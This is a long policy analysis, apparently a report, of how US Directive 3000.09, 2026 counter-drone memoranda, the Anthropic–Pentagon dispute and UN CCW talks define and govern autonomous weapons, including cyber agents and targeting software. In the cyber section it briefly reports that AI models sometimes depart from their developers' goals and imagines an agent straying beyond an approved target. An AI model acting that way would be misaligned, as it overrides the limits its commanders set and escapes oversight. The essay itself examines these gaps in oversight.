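Supporters of the exemption can point to a long record. Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that dozens of militaries already use missile defences and that this use is broadly accepted. Governments that depend on these weapons have reason to keep them out of new rules, and some have sought the same exemption in the UN talks. The weapons also guard a known place and fire at objects, which should limit the harm they can do.

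Those limits are more convincing for Phalanx than for Patriot. Phalanx's gun reaches 1.5 km, so it can hit only what comes close to the ship, while Patriot's interceptors travel tens of kilometres. Restricting a weapon to materiel targets also doesn't protect people if the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile. Even Phalanx has shot down a friendly aircraft. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's gun hit an American plane towing a practice target, though both crew members survived.

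Senior review ends before a weapon is fielded, so it doesn't slow the weapon's response to an attack. The best argument for the exemption, that only automatic fire is fast enough to stop an incoming missile, therefore supports letting the weapon fire automatically but doesn't explain why it should skip review.

A better defence of the exemption is that the review is burdensome. Under the 2012 directive, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to certify that a weapon met 11 additional requirements. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get through it. If the review deters developers that much, imposing it on missile defences could leave soldiers and sailors without protection. But a waiver could deal with urgent cases, and unlike the exemption, it has to be reported to Congress.

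One objection to the exemption is that it requires an operator to supervise the weapon, yet is justified by attacks that may come too fast for an operator to judge. Shorter warning times therefore strengthen the claim to an exemption while weakening the supervision. Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of Army air defence, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that he also complained of his crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

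A crew can exercise judgment before an attack by deciding when to switch to automatic and which areas to leave clear for returning aircraft. That works only if they understand what each mode will do, which the battalion's tactical director apparently did not on April 2. It also depends on the military service that runs the weapon. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis as a case study in organizational policy. An exemption based on the type of weapon applies regardless of how well the crew is prepared.

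Senior review might not have prevented the 2003 deaths. If the process had existed in 1984, officials would have reviewed a weapon that crews were told not to use in automatic mode, and they might reasonably have approved it. The danger grew after 1991, when the Army changed how it used Patriot. A review tied to development and fielding could easily have missed that change, unless officials had treated one of the later upgrades as a new weapon.

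The first stage of senior review comes early enough to fix bad design, but only if the officials ask the people who will operate the weapon. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when operators can comment on software only during final testing, because by then it is too late to change the basic design. Confusing displays are one common result.

The word "defensive" also describes a weapon's mission and does not limit what the weapon can do. The Patriot system that killed the Tornado's crew had permission to fire in self-defense. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in the 2023 exemption for uncrewed vehicles "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". If a drone enters enemy territory, almost any weapon on it could count as defending it. Kallenborn said a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon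 could fight enemy tanks it wandered near.

Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, pointed to a different problem with the 2023 text. The supervisor may now be far from the weapon, and the weapon may still fire if the network fails and no one can see what it is doing. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if a fault makes the weapon fire.

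### Counter-drone weapons and the autumn 2026 memoranda

Better defences against drones are needed. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes that damaged structures at 26 sites with US equipment through August. Iran or militias it backs claimed the strikes. Weapons that can shoot down large numbers of drones fit the exemption's reference to saturation attacks.

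An attack by a single drone is often not time-critical. From 2 km away, an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives in about seven seconds. A propeller-driven attack drone at 50 metres a second takes 40 seconds, and a small quadcopter at 15 metres a second takes more than two minutes. The quadcopter attack may still be urgent if the radar first detects it at 300 metres, which leaves 20 seconds. The directive sets no threshold for warning time or number of attackers, so officials can treat almost any drone attack as time-critical.

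In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, also repeated the mistaken belief that the directive requires a person to approve every attack. Allen points out that the directive expressly exempted counter-drone defences from senior review. The misunderstanding may have held developers back more than the directive did.

Hegseth has since pushed for speed. His memorandum of September 28, 2026, requires officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone weapons as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports. The department's summary, published in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), lists four kinds of approval to speed up:

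| Approval | Change |
|---|---|
| Authority to operate, the clearance to run a system on military networks | A single process for the whole department, meant to take days or weeks instead of months for tested systems |
| Use of radio frequencies | The chief information officer must review the process and recommend ways to speed it up |
| Weapons safety review | No repeat for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk |
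| Legal review | Generally finished within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and shared between parts of the department |

The summary does not mention the senior review. The case for exempting counter-drone weapons from that review relies heavily on the other checks they must pass, and the memorandum shortens two of the most important, the safety and legal reviews. But it does not change the rules on operational use or authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

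Avoiding repeat safety reviews makes sense when a second base wants a weapon that has already passed at the first. But Patriot became more dangerous to friendly aircraft when the sky around it filled up, even though the system itself hadn't changed. It therefore matters whether busier airspace would count as a "material change." More than a million drones are legally registered in the United States, and most drone flights are lawful, so a counter-drone weapon there could operate among far more harmless aircraft than hostile ones, as Patriot did in Iraq.

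The memorandum also makes requests harder to deny. Officials who deny one must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If officials take more than 30 days to act, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Officials may grant interim or conditional approval when testing supports a low or manageable risk. The summary lists no similar requirement to justify an approval.

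Under a corrected version dated November 5, officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The earlier version named a deputy general counsel and said this official would help coordinate a fielding review. The new version removes that line, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

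Civil aviation authorities provide some separate oversight. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that five departments agreed on November 9 on a joint process for evaluating counter-drone technology. The Federal Aviation Administration and its partners had already completed a safety assessment of the Pentagon's high-energy laser. The new process is meant to keep these weapons from interfering with aircraft and navigation equipment. It addresses part of the danger to airliners but does not replace checking how a weapon's software decides that a drone is hostile.

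## Cyber tools and targeting software outside the weapons rules

A counter-drone gun has built-in targeting software, so testing the gun also tests the software. But an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks, or a program that ranks targets for a commander, can be separate from any weapon. Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes cyberspace capabilities, and it covers targeting software only if officials treat the software as part of a weapon.

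### The cyber exclusion

The Pentagon excluded cyber capabilities from the directive in 2012 and again in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran its emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that "a number of different policies" already governed how the military develops, deploys and uses cyber systems. The department therefore saw no need to add a cyber requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

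Horowitz's answer relies on the familiar argument that other rules already cover the matter, but he did not name the policies or say whether any of them deals with autonomy. A policy could require a senior officer to approve every cyber operation and still not address whether software may choose further targets once the operation has begun.

There are reasons to regulate cyber tools separately. Most cyber tools don't kill anyone, and the directive's requirement that a weapon stay within an intended geographic area is hard to apply to a computer network. The software flaw that a tool exploits might also be fixed before top officials finish reviewing the tool, once before development and again before fielding. However, a program that spreads beyond its intended network is a clear example of the unintended engagements the directive is meant to prevent.

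The danger has grown since 2012, when cyber tools that worked alone generally followed steps their developers had written in advance. An operator can now give an AI agent a goal and leave it to work out the steps. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude can carry out tasks without ongoing direction when it has access to tools. Models like Claude sometimes depart from their developers' goals, and the court noted that this risk is greater when they act with little or no supervision.

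The military already uses Claude for cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The district court found that Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations, but we can't tell from that permission how much of any operation Claude carried out by itself.

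Suppose a commander approves an operation against the computers of one enemy air-defense unit, and the agent discovers that the unit shares a server with a civilian hospital. If a drone strayed from its target in a comparable way, the directive would require it to stop or ask for instructions. The exclusion removes that requirement for the agent, even if shutting down the server would have serious physical consequences. The policies that Horowitz did not name may fill this gap.

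The June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive may fill part of this gap, because it also sets standards for AI across the national security agencies. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when it drifts. These standards apply to the AI itself, so they should cover a cyber agent as well as a missile. But the memorandum leaves accountability with agency leaders and commanders, so it does not replace the outside reviewers in a senior review.

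### How software shapes a strike that a person approves

Targeting software can heavily influence a strike without meeting the directive's "select and engage" test. For example, an army hunting for mobile missile launchers might use software that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals to score how closely each vehicle resembles a launcher. The software shows an officer a list of the vehicles above a set score, ranked by urgency, and may suggest a drone to attack each one. The officer approves or rejects each entry, and a drone attacks the approved vehicles.

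The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive because a person selected its target. The software does not engage targets or formally select them, but it determines which vehicles the officer considers, in what order and on what evidence. For example, it does not show the officer a launcher that scores just below the cut-off.

How much time officers have to approve targets then matters a great deal. Suppose the software scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 200 are launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other vehicles. The list then contains 180 launchers and 499 other vehicles, so nearly three-quarters of the entries are wrong. Assume that a careful officer rejects 95% of the wrong entries, a hurried one rejects half, and both approve every launcher.

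| | Ten minutes per entry | Thirty seconds per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review the list | 113 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Launchers approved | 180 | 180 |
| Other vehicles approved | 25 | About 250 |

The hurried officer approves more mistaken targets than real ones. The directive classifies the drones the same way in both cases because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time for selecting a target and no standard of evidence.

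The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires a weapon's controls to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give them transparent feedback on the system's status. If officials decide that the targeting program is not a weapon, these requirements apply to the drone's controls but not to the screen on which the officer chooses the target, where they would help.

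Israel's Lavender and Gospel are the best-known programs that suggest targets for people to approve, and the Israeli army disputes press accounts of how it has used them. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, an established acquisition program rather than an experiment. According to CSIS, this effectively made Maven the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services. The Army and the Marine Corps have their own arrangements to use it.

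CSIS also notes that Maven gives commanders a shared intelligence picture but was not built to plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. That makes it more like the launcher-hunting software than a program that commands an attack. Its new status presumably subjects it to ordinary acquisition rules, but those don't amount to a senior review of how it influences the choice of targets.

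NOTUS reports that the military has recently used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. The same article says the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI, which is fair for AI that only advises but too broad overall, because the directive's testing rules apply to AI inside a weapon. Just Security notes that in the Iran war, AI already automated or advised on steps before and after anyone aims a weapon.

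Congress has drawn a similar line between advice and decisions on nuclear weapons. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft ban on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch does not cover using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill on June 2. Software could therefore still recommend which sites to destroy.

### The proposal to count software as a weapon

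CSIS wants the Pentagon to redefine an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". It argues that the directive already tests for what a system does, so there is no good reason to apply that test only to physical systems.

The war in Ukraine shows why militaries want targeting software. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and a single small attack drone can need a team of three to six people. An army that wants to use thousands of drones at once has a strong incentive to let software assign the targets.

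Because the weapons rules exclude targeting software, companies could split an autonomous weapon into two products. One company could sell a program that assigns targets, and another a drone that attacks only those targets. Each product might look harmless on its own, since the program carries no explosives and the drone doesn't choose its targets, but together they select and attack targets with no person involved.

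Officials can already deal with this under the current directive. An operator must be a person, so a target that software chose is not "selected by an operator", and a drone that attacks it can't qualify as semi-autonomous. This supports Just Security's view that the definitions need clarification rather than an overhaul. Just Security asks the Pentagon to explain how it would classify AI agents that plan and carry out a series of actions, a use that the company Scale AI markets as "agentic warfare".

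The CSIS definition would still matter because it would require the program itself to pass testing and review. DefenseScoop reports that a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If the program counted as the weapon, a major update would require a new review even if the drones stayed the same. This could be a heavy burden for software that changes every few weeks, because officials would have to decide repeatedly which updates were substantial.

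Critics of a wider definition worry that it would cover ordinary command software. CSIS invites that objection by adding that the directive would apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". An AI agent that schedules fuel deliveries could meet that description.

Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, shows how hard the broad wording would be to apply. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now also has tools for keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, analyzing live video with AI and sending secure messages. Nearly all of these can contribute to a killing. Under the formal definition, Delta would become an autonomous weapon only if it could choose targets and have them attacked without a person's approval. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject the broad wording, but a weak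 argument against the formal definition.

The narrower wording would leave out the launcher-hunting software, since an officer approves every target, yet most of today's concern is about programs of that kind. CSIS anticipates software that will act without an operator and favors building it quickly. It argues that people can't process the volume of data future warfare will produce and that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now.

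Human approval also makes a legal difference, because an officer can refuse a recommendation, has duties under the law of war, and can later explain the decision to an investigator. Horowitz argues that governing military AI should mean keeping people responsible and accountable. Treating every recommendation as an autonomous attack could weaken that responsibility by letting officers blame the machine.

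But holding someone responsible after a strike doesn't make the target list more accurate beforehand. The hurried officer in the example above is accountable for some 250 mistaken approvals, but the army could have prevented many of them by measuring the software's error rate and giving the officer more time. The software should be tested even though human approval is a good reason not to call it an autonomous weapon. The House committee's draft defense act takes roughly this approach, since it would extend to AI that only recommends uses of force.

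### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon included a usage policy that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used its model.

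In his statement of February 26, 2026, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that they might prove critical to national defense, but objected that current AI was not reliable enough and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

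Set beside the Pentagon's own directive, the company's limits left out much of the same ground:

| Use of AI | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Excluded | Allowed |
| Ranking targets for a person to approve | Probably excluded, if the software is not part of a weapon | Apparently allowed |
| Defensive weapon that fires by itself while an operator supervises | Covered, often exempt from senior review | Unclear |
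| Weapon that selects and attacks people with no operator involved | Covered, allowed after senior review | Prohibited |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Outside its subject | Prohibited |

The status of the defensive weapon is unclear because the two sides used different terms. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can stop it, while Amodei's description covers only weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely". The contract's phrase may also cover more than his statement did, because "warfare" could include software that directs a fleet of drones, which "weapons" might not.

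The Pentagon wanted to replace both prohibitions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The clause would have tied the limits on Claude to what the law permitted. The directive lets senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons, so the clause could have made Claude available for that use, which Anthropic considered unsafe.

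The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its technology.

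This argument is strongest against exceptions that a company grants case by case. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A private company would then be deciding whether to grant a waiver, perhaps in the middle of a battle. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operational decisions beyond the usage limits. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

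Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

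Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. It also held that Hegseth had broken the first statute, which Congress wrote to prevent sabotage by adversaries. Officials had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model after the military deployed it. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

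The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. In its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, the court traced the label to Anthropic's refusal to authorize mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

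On September 25 the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

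Even a final victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits to Pentagon contracts. Both lawsuits concern the government's power to penalize a supplier, and neither requires a court to decide which weapons count as autonomous. The June presidential memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their technology. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that Congress should set the limits instead.

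## Definitions of autonomous weapons in the United Nations talks

The Pentagon and Anthropic could each choose their own definition of an autonomous weapon, but the 128 countries at the United Nations talks in Geneva have to agree on one, and any of them can block it. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the convention as a framework with five protocols, each setting rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

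The member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the chair drafts a report after each session and the states adopt it by consensus. In 2023 the states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could therefore write parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected these parts in a "rolling text", which he revised during the talks.

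States have argued about the definition from the start because it determines which of their own weapons any later rule would restrict. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech by the chair about the talks, lists three of the disputes: whether to include existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must have, and whether non-lethal weapons count. States also disagree about whether a machine's autonomy depends on how sophisticated it is or on which steps it carries out without a person.

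### Definitions based on sophistication and on function

Britain used a very demanding definition of autonomy. In a 2017 doctrine publication on uncrewed aircraft, its Ministry of Defence wrote that an autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action for itself. It classed machines that followed programmed rules as automated. For example, if a commander wanted to keep enemy supplies from crossing a river, a drone that attacked every truck on the bridge would be automated. To count as autonomous, it would have to understand the commander's aim and work out that it should also watch a nearby ford.

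China's position paper of April 2018 listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

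The list is cumulative, so a weapon that lacks even one feature falls outside the definition.

The American definition is the "select and engage" test, which doesn't depend on how sophisticated a weapon is. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition in the debate to the Pentagon's 2012 directive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a similar test. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a tank.

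These two functional definitions differ mainly in the weight they give to how an army uses the weapon. A US statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, and autonomous if it circles over an area to find tanks itself.

The expert group adopted its working characterization on September 4, 2026, in paragraph 25 of its final report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The combination must be able to do this without intervention by a human operating the system.

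Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded how it understood this wording. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. A weapon stays within the definition if people set only the characteristics of possible targets, but it apparently falls outside if they have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

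That exclusion closely resembles the Pentagon's rule on specific target groups and has the same problem with a swarm whose targets scatter before it arrives. It also fits poorly with the emphasis on capability, because it seems to exempt the American missile, which can hunt for tanks by itself even when an operator has aimed it at one tank. In the August 31 debate, some delegations worried that leaving out fire-and-forget weapons could make the characterization too narrow, according to another United Nations transcript.

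A late change of wording widened the definition by replacing "functionally integrated" components with components "operating together". The earlier phrase suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. The chair said that the two phrases meant the same thing. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, because in a military network the sensor that finds a target, the program that checks it and the weapon that attacks it may change from one strike to the next. A sensor could therefore become part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can supply data to one. Some states might then have to give the sensor the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

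However, the broader wording would make it harder for companies to escape the definition by selling targeting software and drones as separate products.

### Five weapons under five definitions

A naval close-in gun such as Phalanx fires automatically at incoming missiles while a crew supervises it. The Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. The people who launch the drone choose the area and the kind of signal, but nobody chooses the particular radar.

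The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone with rotors. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it in 2020 against retreating fighters and their convoys. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously. The manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack.

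Russia's V2U is a winged attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence, which has examined wreckage, reported in 2025 that the V2U uses AI to search for and select targets, and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukraine has an interest in portraying the drone as dangerous, and it is easier to identify a computer in the wreckage than to work out how Russian crews use the drone. In the table, Ukraine's account is treated as correct.

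An anti-vehicle mine explodes when a heavy or metallic object passes over it. In *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, Al Qubaisi (2025) counts these mines as autonomous weapons.

| Weapon | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 | US directive, 2023 | ICRC, 2021 | UN expert group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval close-in gun | No | No: the crew can stop it | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, if it can kill people |
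| Harpy | No | No: it doesn't learn | Yes, arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Kargu-2 | No | No: it doesn't learn | Only if it has an autonomous mode | When it attacks unaided | Yes, if it can attack unaided |
| V2U | No | No: it seeks certain kinds of target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-vehicle mine | No | No: it doesn't learn | Fits the definition, but the directive excludes mines | Yes, as a rudimentary case | Unclear |

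The British and Chinese definitions cover none of the five, while the ICRC's can cover all of them. The mine is hard to classify under the expert group's text, which requires a weapon to identify, select *and* engage. A pressure fuse engages anything heavy enough, but it can hardly be said to identify anything. A newer mine that recognizes the sound of a tank would fit the definition much better. The November 2024 draft had required a weapon to "identify and/or select", which was a little easier to meet.

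### Bans that cost nothing

If the definition is narrow enough, a state can support a ban without giving up any weapon. China said in 2018 that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its five-part definition would have left it free to use the Harpys it had bought from Israel in the 1990s. The ban would mostly have applied to weapons that couldn't be stopped, which few armies would want, and that attacked indiscriminately, which the law of war already forbids.

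Britain opposed a new treaty, and its definition of autonomous weapons let the government say it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons while it kept working on drones that other countries would have called autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. British policy has relied on a different test since 2022, when the Ministry of Defence said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement".

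A demanding definition can also come to cover more weapons as technology improves. Britain's old definition required a machine to understand a commander's intent, which seemed far-fetched in 2017. Today's AI agents come much closer to that, so the definition might cover some future weapons. It would still exclude the V2U, which can kill people without understanding anything about the war.

Defenders of a narrow definition reply that the major military powers won't accept anything else, and that getting them to join a modest ban is worth more than adopting an ambitious one they ignore. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a good precedent. It bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but doesn't restrict the many lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, and China, Russia and the United States all joined it. However, a Chinese company had already put a laser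 of the banned kind on the market, whereas China's definition of autonomous weapons covers no comparable product.

The 2026 talks also give reason to doubt that a narrow definition would persuade the holdouts. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules of any kind because they considered existing law sufficient. In 2024, Russia had called even a discussion framed around prohibitions and regulations premature, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

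States accepted the fairly broad wording of paragraph 25 partly because it imposes no duties. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that paragraph 25 was descriptive and open to later change. States may resist a definition much more in a treaty than in a report.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

If the only possible rule is a ban, a state that owns a missile-defence gun has a strong incentive to insist on a narrow definition that excludes it. Supporters of the "two-tier approach" want to remove that incentive by defining autonomous weapons broadly, prohibiting the worst of them and regulating the rest. The state could then accept that its gun is autonomous and still keep it.

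The idea developed from the expert group's earlier reports. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarizes a report in which the group told states not to deploy weapons that cannot comply with international law, and to limit the targets, duration and scope of the others.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has the same structure. It prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and of any whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, states should:

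- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for example through learning during the operation;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

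An army could use a Harpy under these rules by restricting it to one kind of military radar, a stretch of desert and a two-hour flight. A single drone can make only one mistaken attack, because it destroys itself when it strikes. If the army launched 50 of them over a region with several airports, the same error in recognizing radars could cause 50 mistaken attacks, and the commander would find it much harder to show that the effects were predictable. The definition applies equally to both operations, so the protection comes from the limits on use.

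The upper tier bans weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, which adds little because using them is already unlawful. States could also use the high bar to separate the two tiers. In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it described with the same five features, and "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. If states adopted that division, the broad definition would cover the V2U, but the ban would not.

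The upper tier also shrank during 2026. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair removed a paragraph on these matters on September 3. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland said it would judge the text partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", and on a first reading thought it did.

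### The word "lethal"

The talks have always concerned "lethal" autonomous weapons, and some delegations consider lethality essential to the definition. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* reports an objection from an earlier session that non-lethal systems can have lethal effects. According to a United Nations transcript, Sierra Leone wants to delete "lethal" because it has no basis in the law of war, which protects objects as well as civilians, and protects civilians from injury as well as death.

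Whether the definition mentions loss of life matters most for weapons meant to destroy objects. An autonomous drone that attacks an unstaffed electrical substation may kill nobody at the site, although patients in a nearby hospital could die when the power fails. The December 2025 draft covered such cases in a separate clause, which kept a weapon in scope even if someone could use it only to injure people or damage objects. The September text instead puts "loss of life" in the definition.

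Read literally, the new wording could make a weapon's status depend on whether people happen to be at the target, so a Harpy would be lethal only if the radar's crew was there. The chair's explanation avoids this by applying "capable of" to the manner of engagement too. A Harpy would then always count because its warhead can kill, but a weapon that can only jam or entangle other drones would probably fall outside the definition. Future negotiators could also set aside the chair's statement more easily than words in the text.

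### Weapons aimed at objects

Like the Pentagon, the ICRC distinguishes people from objects, but it uses the distinction to decide which weapons to ban. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and asks states not to narrow it. The paper proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and to restrict the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

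The ICRC supports the ban because it is difficult to recognize who may lawfully be attacked. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would not pose a serious risk of attacking them. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons.

The limit on objects addresses the risk that a target's legal status will change before the weapon strikes. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus is a lawful target only while an army is using it, for example to carry troops. An autonomous weapon programmed to find the bus could strike after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

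These two proposals would sort the five weapons differently from the definitions. A naval gun used only against missiles would remain lawful, as would a Harpy used only against military radars. A Kargu-2 or V2U that picked out soldiers by itself would be illegal. An anti-vehicle mine might break the second rule, since most cannot tell a tank from a bus. But a rule about objects would not fully protect people, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

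The expert group's draft that the ICRC was commenting on included neither proposal. The ICRC noted that earlier versions of the rolling text had included a restriction to military objectives by nature, and said that removing it significantly undermined the text.

### Existing defensive weapons

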